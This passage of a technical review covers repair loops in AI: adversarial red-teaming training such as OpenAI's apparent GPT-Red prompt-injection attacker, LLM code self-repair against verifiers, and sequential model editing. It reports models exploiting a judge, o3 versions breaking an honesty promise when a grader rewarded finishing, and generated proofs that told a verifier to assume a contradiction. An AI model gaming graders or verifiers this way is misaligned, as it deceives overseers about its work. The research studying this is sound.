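With the judge that scored answers one at a time, rewards during training looked better than with the full method, but the resulting model was less safe. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge. The learning attacker mattered less on HarmBench, where the rate was 4.7 per cent with it and 5.1 per cent without it. The increase in refusals also varied between models. Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts fell from 100 to 94.4 per cent for Qwen and from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent for Llama.

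In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to keep the grader from falling behind by training it too, on labels chosen by majority vote among several other models. Over ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on their largest defender fell from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on one benchmark, though not steadily. The largest grader's accuracy rose from 97 to 98.2 per cent, but the smallest grader reached only 56.2 per cent, up from 48.2, on a task with three possible labels.

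When the grader changes, so does the specification, and an answer that failed in one round may pass in the next. The counting argument for CEGIS holds only for a fixed specification. Tan and colleagues do not analyse whether their game has an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that the loop may amplify the grader's errors from round to round.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, trained an attacker called GPT-Red with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. *GPT-Red* calls this the largest documented training run devoted to safety. Most of the training concerned prompt injections. Each iteration had these steps:

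1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as exposing simulated private data.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it alters anything that a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also completes the task.
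6. Both models update their weights.

The defender cannot win by refusing everything, because it has to finish the task.

In a controlled run with a smaller defender, attack success repeatedly rose when the attacker found a strategy that worked and fell as the defender learned to resist it. As in Go, a loop that stopped while attack success was low would return a defender that the next strategy could beat.

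The defender's score on attacks it had not trained on still rose almost steadily, and it ended up more robust than defenders trained against fixed attackers. Later attackers were also better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. The Go experiments showed the same pattern, which suggests that both sides were improving rather than cycling.

To keep the attacker from settling on a few similar strategies, OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single strategy worked on all of them. In one experiment, an attacker trained against nine fixed defenders learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses, and the attacks it found for one often failed against the others.

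OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, a model for public use. It had done the same with attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors since GPT-5.2. Across releases, this is again a loop in rounds, with each new model training on attacks that worked on the previous ones.

The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back whole datasets and all software tasks. On these held-out tests, the model's robustness rose above 50 per cent and reached 89 per cent on the best of them, where about one attack in nine still succeeded. On one hard class of direct injections, robustness was 95.9 per cent, against 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, which had trained without such an attacker. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a sixth as many failures on a direct-injection benchmark as GPT-5.5,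 which was four months older.

In another exercise, GPT-Red generated new attacks against each model in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition. Fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the human-written attacks from the competition, apart from one case that the grader scored wrongly.

A success rate per attempt can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeded 4 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 50 attempts would give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. The real risk could be lower, because attempts are not independent (some scenarios may resist every attack) and the exercise left out the other safeguards around a deployed model. But GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so its weights had not adapted to the model it was attacking. An attacker trained directly against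 that model might succeed more often, as in Go, where attackers trained against the finished defender found weaknesses that earlier attackers had missed.

*GPT-Red* says that "robustness remains far from solved" and describes a plan to keep training stronger attackers and defenders in the hope of keeping pace with more capable adversaries.

New failures appeared within months. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that in September OpenAI disclosed a class of injections that could spread between simulated agents. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against the new class.

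OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6, including over longer interactions. OpenAI ran new rounds of automated attacks and re-tested the model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Such re-testing can catch old failures that return, but only those that were recorded. OpenAI also used failures from automated red-teaming to strengthen the safeguards around its models, including classifiers that detect cyber abuse. These repairs don't change the model's weights.

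OpenAI does not expect the loop to finish. In a post about protecting its web browser agent, it compares prompt injection to online scams and describes it as a long-term problem that will need continual work.

### What a clean round proves

Suppose a round of red-teaming finds no failures in 3,000 independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If the failure rate p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller at any higher rate. A tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A model at that limit would still fail on about 1,000 of a million similar prompts. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million tests with no failures.

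Many test sets are much smaller. Liu and colleagues used a HarmBench set of 321 plain harmful requests. Even a perfect score on a random sample of that size would only put an upper bound of about 0.9 per cent on the failure rate.

The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 variants of each of ten attacks, and all the variants of an attack succeed or fail together, there are effectively ten tests and the bound is about 26 per cent.

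Stopping at the first clean round weakens the result further. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1 per cent and the loop's repairs achieve nothing, each round of 3,000 fresh tests still has about a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one clean round is 64 per cent. To keep the overall risk of a false assurance at 5 per cent, each of the 20 rounds would need about 6,000 tests. Alternatively, the developers could set aside 3,000 fresh prompts and use them only once, after the loop has stopped.

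Grader errors add uncertainty. If the grader detects only half of the failures, a round of 3,000 tests with no detected failures bounds the true failure rate at about 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The bound applies only to the version that the developers tested.

All of this holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. An attacker does not draw prompts at random and can use the same failure every time, even if ordinary users would meet it only once in ten million prompts. Finding no failures in a sample of ordinary prompts gives almost no evidence about whether such a failure exists.

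### Learning to satisfy the grader

Even a much larger test would count only the failures the grader recognises. A model might learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want, and these two policies give the same answers whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

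Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded one kind of behaviour and the developers wanted another, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If a copy's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is at least partly seeking reward. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model that read them in a prompt might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the evaluator wanted.

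Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
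| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Sensitivity to the grader also rose over the run, on average, in 14 coding tests about harmless style preferences. Sensitivity to what users or developers wanted changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved.

This experiment shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that red-teaming loops do, because these versions of o3 had no safety training and did not come from such a loop. Cheating seems to make reward-seeking worse. When Højmark and colleagues tested an open OpenAI model trained to cheat on its tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

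A fix loop has trouble removing this fault, because a model that correctly predicts the grader produces no counterexamples. When such a model does fail, retraining may only correct its prediction of what the grader rewards in that situation, without changing its objective. The usual remedy is to add prompts on which the right answer and the rewarded answer differ. But if the same grader scores those prompts, it will reward the wrong answer, and the loop will train the model to give it.

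## Language models that correct their own code against a verifier

A fix loop can also leave a language model's weights unchanged and update only its prompt. After each failed check, the model receives the verifier's error message or counterexample as text and writes another program. It can use information from earlier failures only if the prompt contains it.

### What acceptance proves

A program that the verifier accepts meets the specification, even if the model used none of the counterexamples correctly and produced the program by chance. It may still not be the program the user wanted.

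The access-control system in *AutoCedar* shows how large that gap can be. It checks each policy against a plan made of floors (requests the policy must allow) and ceilings (limits on what it may allow). The system computes the plan from small pieces that a reviewer (a person or another model) has approved. On 200 cases with known correct policies, the loop returned 197 policies. All of them passed their plans, and 178 matched the correct policy. In the other 19, the plan was wrong, usually because a floor included requests that the correct policy denies.

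*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write 77 textbook algorithms and prove them correct in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus search for much of the proof automatically, while Lean needs it written out in detail. In Dafny, the verifier accepted programs from Google's Gemini 3 Flash for 43 of the 77 algorithms, but a language model acting as judge rejected 12 of the 43. Some of the models' programs implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which the specification did not rule out. Others told the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. A loop can reject programs that contain such assumptions, but ruling out the simplified algorithms requires a better specification.

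### Why the counting argument fails

CEGIS terminates because its learner never proposes a program that fails a stored counterexample, and always finds one that passes them all if it exists. A language model guarantees neither property, even with every counterexample in its prompt. Ordinary software can enforce the first by running each proposal on the stored counterexamples and sending back those that fail. But the model may then keep proposing programs that fail these tests and never find a correct one.

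Under greedy decoding, a model always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt gives the same program. If the prompt contains only the task, the last program and its error, the loop repeats forever once any program recurs, like the alarm that kept only its newest counterexample. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that greedy retries returned identical programs and switched to random sampling. Even then, 33 to 68 per cent of retries that showed a model its failed program produced a nearly identical one, compared with 2 to 14 per cent of retries that showed only the original task.

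Without a verifier, the loop can also make programs worse. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models fix bugs repeatedly with nothing to check the results. The models consistently reported bugs in correct programs, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. They often ended up adding and removing the same changes indefinitely. A verifier prevents this damage by stopping the loop at the first correct program.

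### The 4/δ theorem

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, prove a termination theorem that does not depend on remembering counterexamples. They assume that a program must clear four stages in order:

1. The model writes the code.
2. The code compiles.
3. The model finds the loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop and that the proof relies on.
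4. An automatic solver completes the proof.

Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, whatever happened before. After a failure, the loop retries the same stage and never returns to an earlier one.

Let E be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The first attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − δ it fails and leaves the loop where it started, so

E = 1 + (1 − δ)E, and therefore E = 1/δ.

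If each attempt passes its stage with probability δ, four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, which is 13.3 for δ = 0.3 and 5 for δ = 0.8. The chance of still being at a stage after k attempts is (1 − δ)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so the loop finishes with probability 1.

Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 4/δ − 3, or 10.3 for δ = 0.3. That formula would fit a loop in which one program can pass several stages in a row, so the number of attempts is one more than the number of failures.

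The paper also gives a bound for setting timeouts, but the bound is wrong. Under it, the chance of needing more than k attempts is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, which is true for one stage. With four stages, the successes can fall at many different points in the run, so the true chance is larger by a factor that grows like k³. For δ = 0.3, the constant in the proof is at most 13.3, so an engineer who accepts a 1 per cent risk of timing out would allow 21 attempts. Under the theorem's assumptions, more than 8 per cent of runs would take longer than that, and keeping the risk within 1 per cent requires allowing 30 attempts.

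Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials in which every run reached verification, but these were simulations that used no language model or verifier. For each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9, a script drew 10,000 sets of four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and summed each set. For δ = 0.3, the average sum was 13.316, close to the predicted 13.333. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real loops, because the data were generated from the assumed model. They leave tests with real language models to future work and acknowledge that δ may drift in practice.

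It does list published success rates from 0.36 to 0.88 as typical values of δ. These rates come from different systems on different tasks, mostly in a single attempt, so they do not measure how likely a model is to succeed at a task it has just failed.

The rule against falling back to an earlier stage also matters, because a change that helps the proof can stop the code from compiling. If every failure sent the loop back to the first stage, it would need four successes in a row. With δ = 0.3, that takes 175 attempts on average instead of 13.

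### If every failure lowers the odds

Suppose δ starts at 0.3 and halves after each failure. The chance of never passing a single stage is then

(1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.075) × ... ≈ 0.51.

About half of runs never get past the first stage. Even if δ returns to 0.3 at the start of each stage, only about 6 per cent of runs complete all four.

Let pₙ be the chance that attempt n succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of never succeeding is the product of the terms 1 − pₙ. Each term is at most e^(−pₙ), so the product is zero if the pₙ add up to infinity. If their sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the product is above zero, and some runs never end. In the halving example, the sum is 0.6.

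This condition is weaker than the theorem's assumptions, because attempts need not be independent and δ need not be constant. If the chance of success never drops below some fixed δ, regardless of earlier failures, four stages still take at most 4/δ attempts on average. The chance can even fall towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. With pₙ = 0.3/n, a run is certain to succeed eventually, but about 10 per cent of runs are still failing after 1,000 attempts, and the average number of attempts is infinite.

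The success rate can fall with each attempt even if failures don't make the model worse, because the easier tasks are solved first and drop out. Suppose a model cannot solve half of a set of tasks, and has a 60 per cent chance on every attempt at each of the others. It solves 30 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt. Of the tasks still unsolved before each later attempt, it solves 17 per cent on the second, 8 per cent on the third and 4 per cent on the fourth. The halving rule gives nearly the same rates (30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 per cent), and in both cases about half the tasks are never solved. A clean prompt could help a model misled by its earlier failures, but it would not help with tasks the model cannot solve.

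### Measured success after each failure

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models a first attempt and up to four repairs on short Python problems. Each repair prompt contained the problem, the last program and its error message. The table shows the share of still-unsolved problems that each attempt solved, for four of the models on MBPP, a set of 257 problems. These shares are calculated from the published totals.

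| Model | First attempt | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 25% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 58% | 23% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 63% | 38% | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 56% | 26% | 29% | 0% |

If δ were constant, the values in each row would differ only by chance. The last column is the least reliable, because only 17 to 75 problems per model were left by then. Repair rates also depended on the kind of error, with models repairing about 77 per cent of the programs that used an undefined name but only about 45 per cent of those that ran and gave a wrong answer.

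Kiecker and colleagues followed four existing tools and a plain prompting loop through ten repairs and found a similar decline. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and repairs after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6 per cent when one tool included the tests in its first prompt, but by 871 per cent when the model saw test results only after failing. Much of the larger gain came from information that the first prompt could have contained, so a loop can make repair look more powerful than it is.

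Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fit the decline with a curve,

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t and a larger λ means a faster decline. They tested 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and 13 fitted the curve closely, though six attempts give few points to fit. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11, so each attempt was about a third as effective as the one before. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, and each attempt kept about 63 per cent of the previous one's effectiveness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything in about two attempts, which left no curve to fit.

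If the chance of success follows such a curve with any λ above zero, the chances across all attempts add up to a finite total, so allowing more attempts can never make success certain. But six attempts are too few to tell whether the chance keeps falling or levels off at a small positive constant, which would be enough for eventual success.

### Starting again instead of correcting

Adnan and Kuhn also tested whether clearing the conversation helps. At a point chosen from the fitted curve, the loop deleted everything except the original problem and restarted, with the total still limited to six attempts. All nine models tested scored higher than with continuous repair when the restart came after the curve had lost 80 per cent of its initial value, and seven did when it came at 50 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6 to 82.3 per cent. Some of the decline must therefore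 come from the conversation, not only from the difficulty of the remaining problems. However, several of the gains were only one or two problems, and the restart times came from results on the same benchmark.

Verma went further and discarded the failed program after every attempt. The experiment gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on each of 378 tasks and varied what the model saw after a failure.

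| What each retry showed the model | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also the failing input, expected output and actual output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Also an instruction to explain the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Showing the two smaller models their failed program hurt their performance, and adding the test output made no detectable difference compared with telling them only that it had failed. Adding solved examples of other tasks did not hurt performance, so prompt length is unlikely to be the cause. Verma attributes the harm to the model anchoring on its earlier program and making small edits to an approach that cannot work. The harm was smallest for models whose first attempts were best, which fits this explanation because a better program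 is a better starting point. At 7 billion parameters, the differences were too small to be significant.

The smallest model seemed to gain 12.2 points from feedback when compared with a single attempt, but it lost about 6 points when compared with the same number of uninformed retries. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) likewise argues that repair should be compared with a set of fresh samples with the same output budget.

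Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, ran a similar comparison on programs that control a simulated robot arm. They allowed five retries for each of 252 failed programs, always starting from the original scene. Fresh attempts with no feedback succeeded in 68.3 per cent of cases, while attempts to edit the failed program succeeded in 21.4 per cent. The editing prompt also gave different instructions, so anchoring on the failed program may not explain the whole gap.

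Fresh attempts with a short piece of advice did better than either, at 85.3 per cent. A lookup table matched the advice to the failure, for example telling the model to grasp an object before lifting it. But advice chosen for a different failure in the same task worked just as well, at 86.1 per cent, and so did one fixed piece of advice per task. In a separate test on 700 new scenes, including the fixed advice in the initial prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3 to 36.9 per cent. The model seems to have benefited from general guidance about the task, with no measurable benefit from learning what had gone wrong, whereas in CEGIS all progress comes from the particular counterexample.

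Wrong advice can also make a loop perform worse than blind retries. On a task that required the arm to grip a nut by its rim, the table's advice was to grip objects at the centre, and success fell from 97.5 to 82.5 per cent.

The evidence that language models can correct their own code is better for stronger models and more informative verifiers. Over 15 repairs, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate on *AlgoVeri*'s Dafny tasks, and its remaining errors shifted from syntax to the logic of the proof. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds, so the loop did not follow the orderly sequence of stages that the 4/δ theorem assumes. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds, and with equal computation its repairs were no better than independent samples. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison only for the open model, so some of Gemini's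 improvement may come from more attempts.

The wording of the feedback can matter too. In one experiment, *AutoCedar*'s loop solved 94 of 100 tasks with the verifier's own messages. It solved all 100 when the messages also indicated whether to tighten or loosen the policy and flagged when the model was cycling. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved how well models inferred text-matching patterns, especially when the counterexamples came in clusters.

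*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair loop that verified 725 of the 782 tasks in DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs with missing proof steps.

### Putting the guarantee back

*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes a "CEGIS-style loop" in which a language model writes a function that guides a planning program, and a checker returns a task on which the function breaks a required property. Because the learner is a language model, it can write the same function again, so the loop does not have the CEGIS guarantee.

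Restoring the guarantee requires using symbolic search to select the candidates and the language model only to suggest which to try first. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026) combines symbolic synthesis with language model guidance.

Suppose that, for a fixed prompt, the model gives some correct program probability q. A search that lists programs from most to least likely, without repeats, reaches that program within 1/q proposals, because probabilities add up to 1 and so at most 1/q programs can have probability q or more. Independent sampling also takes 1/q attempts on average, but with no upper limit. With q = 0.001, the search needs at most 1,000 proposals, while 1,000 samples have a 37 per cent chance of missing the program.

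The bound is useful only if q is not tiny, and the search may need a lot of memory to keep the programs in order. If q might be tiny, the loop can alternate between the model's suggestions and an enumeration of all programs from shortest to longest. If the nth program in the enumeration is correct, the loop finds a correct program within 2n proposals, however bad the model's suggestions are. Both guarantees assume that the verifier returns a verdict on every program.

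Sometimes ordinary software can construct a correct answer as a fallback. When *AutoCedar* calculates its own plan, the union of the plan's floors is already a policy that passes. A loop could return that policy whenever the model ran out of attempts, so it would always succeed on these plans, but the published system returns no policy after 20 failures. The fallback is unavailable for some external plans, such as those in the benchmark of 221 tasks, because they can require the policy to allow requests that no floor contains. For the benchmark tasks, the language model has to search for a policy, and it found one for every task, in an average of 1.7 attempts with GPT-5.5 and 2.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

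## Repeated edits to a language model's weights

Model editing corrects a language model's wrong answer by computing a small change to one or a few layers, without retraining the model. An engineer might use it to update a fact that has changed, such as who is president. A fix loop built on editing would make one edit for every wrong answer it finds. The calculation can make a layer's output for the targeted fact exactly right, which retraining on an added example does not guarantee. But all the edits change the same weights, so a new edit can damage earlier ones.

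### How one edit works

Each layer of a typical language model contains a matrix W that turns one list of numbers, the key, into another, the value. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence that in the middle layers the key represents the subject of a sentence and the value what the model recalls about it. Their method, ROME, rewrites one of these matrices in three steps:

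1. Run the model on several texts that end with the subject, such as "Space Needle", and average the keys at its last token. The average is k.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris.
3. Change W so that Wk = v.

The smallest change that achieves this is the rank-one update

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Here v − Wk is the error in the current output, kᵀ is the key written as a row, and kᵀk is its squared length. For any other key q, the same update shifts the output by

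(v − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk).

The fraction measures how much q overlaps with k. When q and k have equal length, it is the cosine of the angle between them. A key at right angles to k is unaffected, one at 60 degrees receives half the correction, and one at 45 degrees receives about 71 per cent.

ROME uses a version of this formula that accounts for how heavily ordinary text uses each direction, to disturb existing memories less. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) show that the shift keeps the same form, with the overlap measured after this adjustment. They found overlapping keys in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most overlaps were close to zero, and larger models had less overlap. But small shifts can add up over thousands of edits, and the oldest edits are most at risk because every later edit can shift them.

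### Patching as solving equations in turn

Each request Wk = v is a set of linear equations in the weights, and the rank-one update moves W to the nearest matrix that satisfies them. Solving equations one at a time in this way is called the Kaczmarz method. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a linear model trained fully on one task after another follows the same method. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) uses it for a memory that a language model updates as it processes its input. Neither paper discusses model editing, so applying the method to edits is an inference from the matching formula. It assumes a single layer with fixed keys and values.

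Take a layer with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one output. Request A has the key (1, 0) and wants the output 1, so w₁ must be 1. Request B has the key (1, 1) and wants the output 3, so w₁ + w₂ must be 3. The keys are 45 degrees apart, and the weights (1, 2) satisfy both requests. Starting from (0, 0), the loop fixes A, then B, then A again, and so on:

| Pass | Weights after fixing A | Weights after fixing B | Output for A at the end of the pass |
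|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (1, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.75) | 1.25 |
| 4 | (1, 1.75) | (1.125, 1.875) | 1.125 |

Fixing B always breaks A again, but the error halves on each full pass and the weights converge to (1, 2). They never reach that point, so a loop that requires exact outputs runs forever, while one that allows an error of 0.01 stops after eight passes. A small error is often harmless in a language model because the right token only has to rank highest.

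After the first pass, each pass multiplies the remaining distance to the solution by at most the squared cosine of the angle between the keys. One pass is enough when the keys are at right angles, but halving the distance can take about 91 passes when the angle is 5 degrees.

Slow convergence can come with little forgetting. Evron and colleagues find that after a single pass over two tasks, forgetting is greatest when the angle between the tasks is intermediate. If the keys are nearly identical and the requests are consistent, fixing one request nearly fixes the other. Evron and colleagues also prove that forgetting tends to zero when the learner keeps cycling through a fixed set of tasks, if some setting of the weights satisfies them all. Without repeats there is no such guarantee, and they construct long task sequences after which the model has lost almost everything it learned earlier.

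Experiments on model editing normally make a single pass through the edits, without going back to repair those that later edits have damaged, so the convergence result does not cover these experiments.

### When requests conflict

Suppose a layer has a single weight w, and one request requires w = 1 while another requires 2w = 4. The first request's update sets w to 1, the second's sets it to 2, and the loop alternates between these values forever. The keys, 1 and 2, point in the same direction, so the layer's output for key 2 is always twice its output for key 1, but the requests require it to be four times as large.

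This can happen even when the facts behind two requests don't contradict each other. If each of a layer's keys is a list of d numbers, at most d keys can be linearly independent. Once the layer's outputs for d such keys are set, its output for any other key is fixed too, because that key is a weighted sum of them.

Edits with similar keys start to fail well before that limit. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, compared two ways of choosing the key on Llama 3 8B. When the keys came from the subject of each sentence, 96.8 per cent of edits worked after 300 edits and 95.6 per cent after 2,000. When they came from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", 54.7 per cent worked after 300 edits and none after 2,000.

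### Gradual and sudden forgetting

An early study of long sequences of edits, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024), applied ROME to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edits came from CounterFact, a collection of false statements to write into a model. In each of four samples of 1,000 facts, almost every new edit succeeded until a turning point, which came between 100 and 1,000 edits. Before that point, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and its answers about related subjects and its scores on language tasks got worse.

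Then a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the earlier edits and fail the language tasks, and new edits no longer worked reliably. Such "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

The sudden collapse was largely a programming problem. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that ROME's code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from a single prompt in others. The denominator is a squared length, and so always positive, only if the same key is used throughout. Mixing the two keys can bring it close to zero, which would explain the enormous updates.

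The corrected code made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J without a sudden collapse. At the end, the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one for 97.9 per cent of the edits, compared with 62.4 per cent with the original code. The edits still damaged the model gradually. The score for leaving related facts unchanged was 80.6 per cent when each edit started from a fresh model, but 59.5 per cent after the whole sequence.

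### Protecting the directions that stored facts use

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) restricts each edit to directions that do not affect the outputs for stored facts. In the two-weight example, suppose the weights are (1, 0), so A is already correct. The output for A depends only on w₁, so changing only w₂ cannot affect it. Raising w₂ to 2 fixes B on the first attempt, and no further passes are needed.

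AlphaEdit collects a language model's keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and measures how heavily they use each direction. It then constructs a projection P that removes the directions in use, so that PK₀ = 0, where K₀ is the matrix of these protected keys. Adding ΔP to the weights therefore leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged, however large Δ is. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits less strictly, by penalizing changes that disturb them. The difference between these two protections resembles that between the hard rule and the averaged barrier in the repair of control policies.

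After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that can edit many facts together. The model's score for leaving related facts alone still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit applied the edits in batches of 100, so the 2,000 edits required 20 successive changes to the weights.

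*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced these success rates and continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models tested preferred the new answer in only 48 to 49 per cent of cases. The test compares two answers, so a model that produced noise would score about 50 per cent. If the models had gone back to their old answers, they would have scored between 8 and 22 per cent, as they did before editing. The result therefore looks more like general damage than the loss of individual edits.

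Llama 3 8B's scores on other tests also fell. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Two anomalies make the exact breaking point uncertain. GPT-J's success rate was back at 97.8 per cent after 10,000 edits, which may be an artefact of the evaluation. Some models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, although their success rates looked excellent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

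### Running out of directions

Once the two-weight layer reaches (1, 2) and protects both A and B, it has no free direction left. A third request with the key (1, −1) gets the output −1, and changing that output would break A or B. In general, if each of a layer's keys has d numbers and r independent keys are protected, the layer has d − r free directions. *O-Edit* (2024) notes that each rank-one edit can add a direction to the total change. If each edit has an independent key and is then protected, it uses up one free direction.

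In the edited layers of Llama 3 8B, each key has 14,336 numbers, far fewer than the 100,000 facts that AlphaEdit protects. *BetaEdit* points out that the protected keys typically use every direction at least slightly, so no direction is strictly free. AlphaEdit treats rarely used directions as free, so every edit shifts the protected outputs a little. Suppose each edit shifts an output by 0.01 per cent of its size. Over 5,000 edits, the shifts add up to about 0.7 per cent if they point in random directions, but to 50 per cent if they all point the same way.

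Exact protection can quickly become impossible in smaller systems. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) studies models that store facts as links between entities, using 256 dimensions. Of the 16 types of link with at least 1,000 protected facts, 15 had no direction in which an edit would leave every protected score unchanged. Exact protection is stricter than necessary, since a score can change without changing the answer.

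Overlap between keys reduces the useful capacity further. *TANSAR* (2026) tests a simple key-value memory with keys of 1,024 numbers. The memory could hold 257 associations before interference passed a set level when the keys were random, but only 58 when the keys shared topics, as real facts do.

### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

*BetaEdit* adds a penalty to AlphaEdit for disturbing the protected facts and extends the projection to earlier edits, recalculating it every 1,000 edits. The experiments applied CounterFact edits one at a time and used a stricter test, in which the new answer had to be the most likely of all possible answers. All three methods in the table took earlier edits into account.

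| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

The methods are almost indistinguishable after 300 edits, so a short test is a poor guide to which will last. With BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B scored 60.1 per cent on MMLU after 300 edits and 57.4 per cent after 10,000. But its accuracy on unrelated facts fell by about half, from 21.8 per cent before editing to 10.2 per cent.

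Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, start from the observation that models survive 10,000 edits much better when the editor solves for all of them together. They derive a way to make edits one at a time that gives the same weights as solving for all the edits so far. Leaving out some weighting constants, the update is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹,

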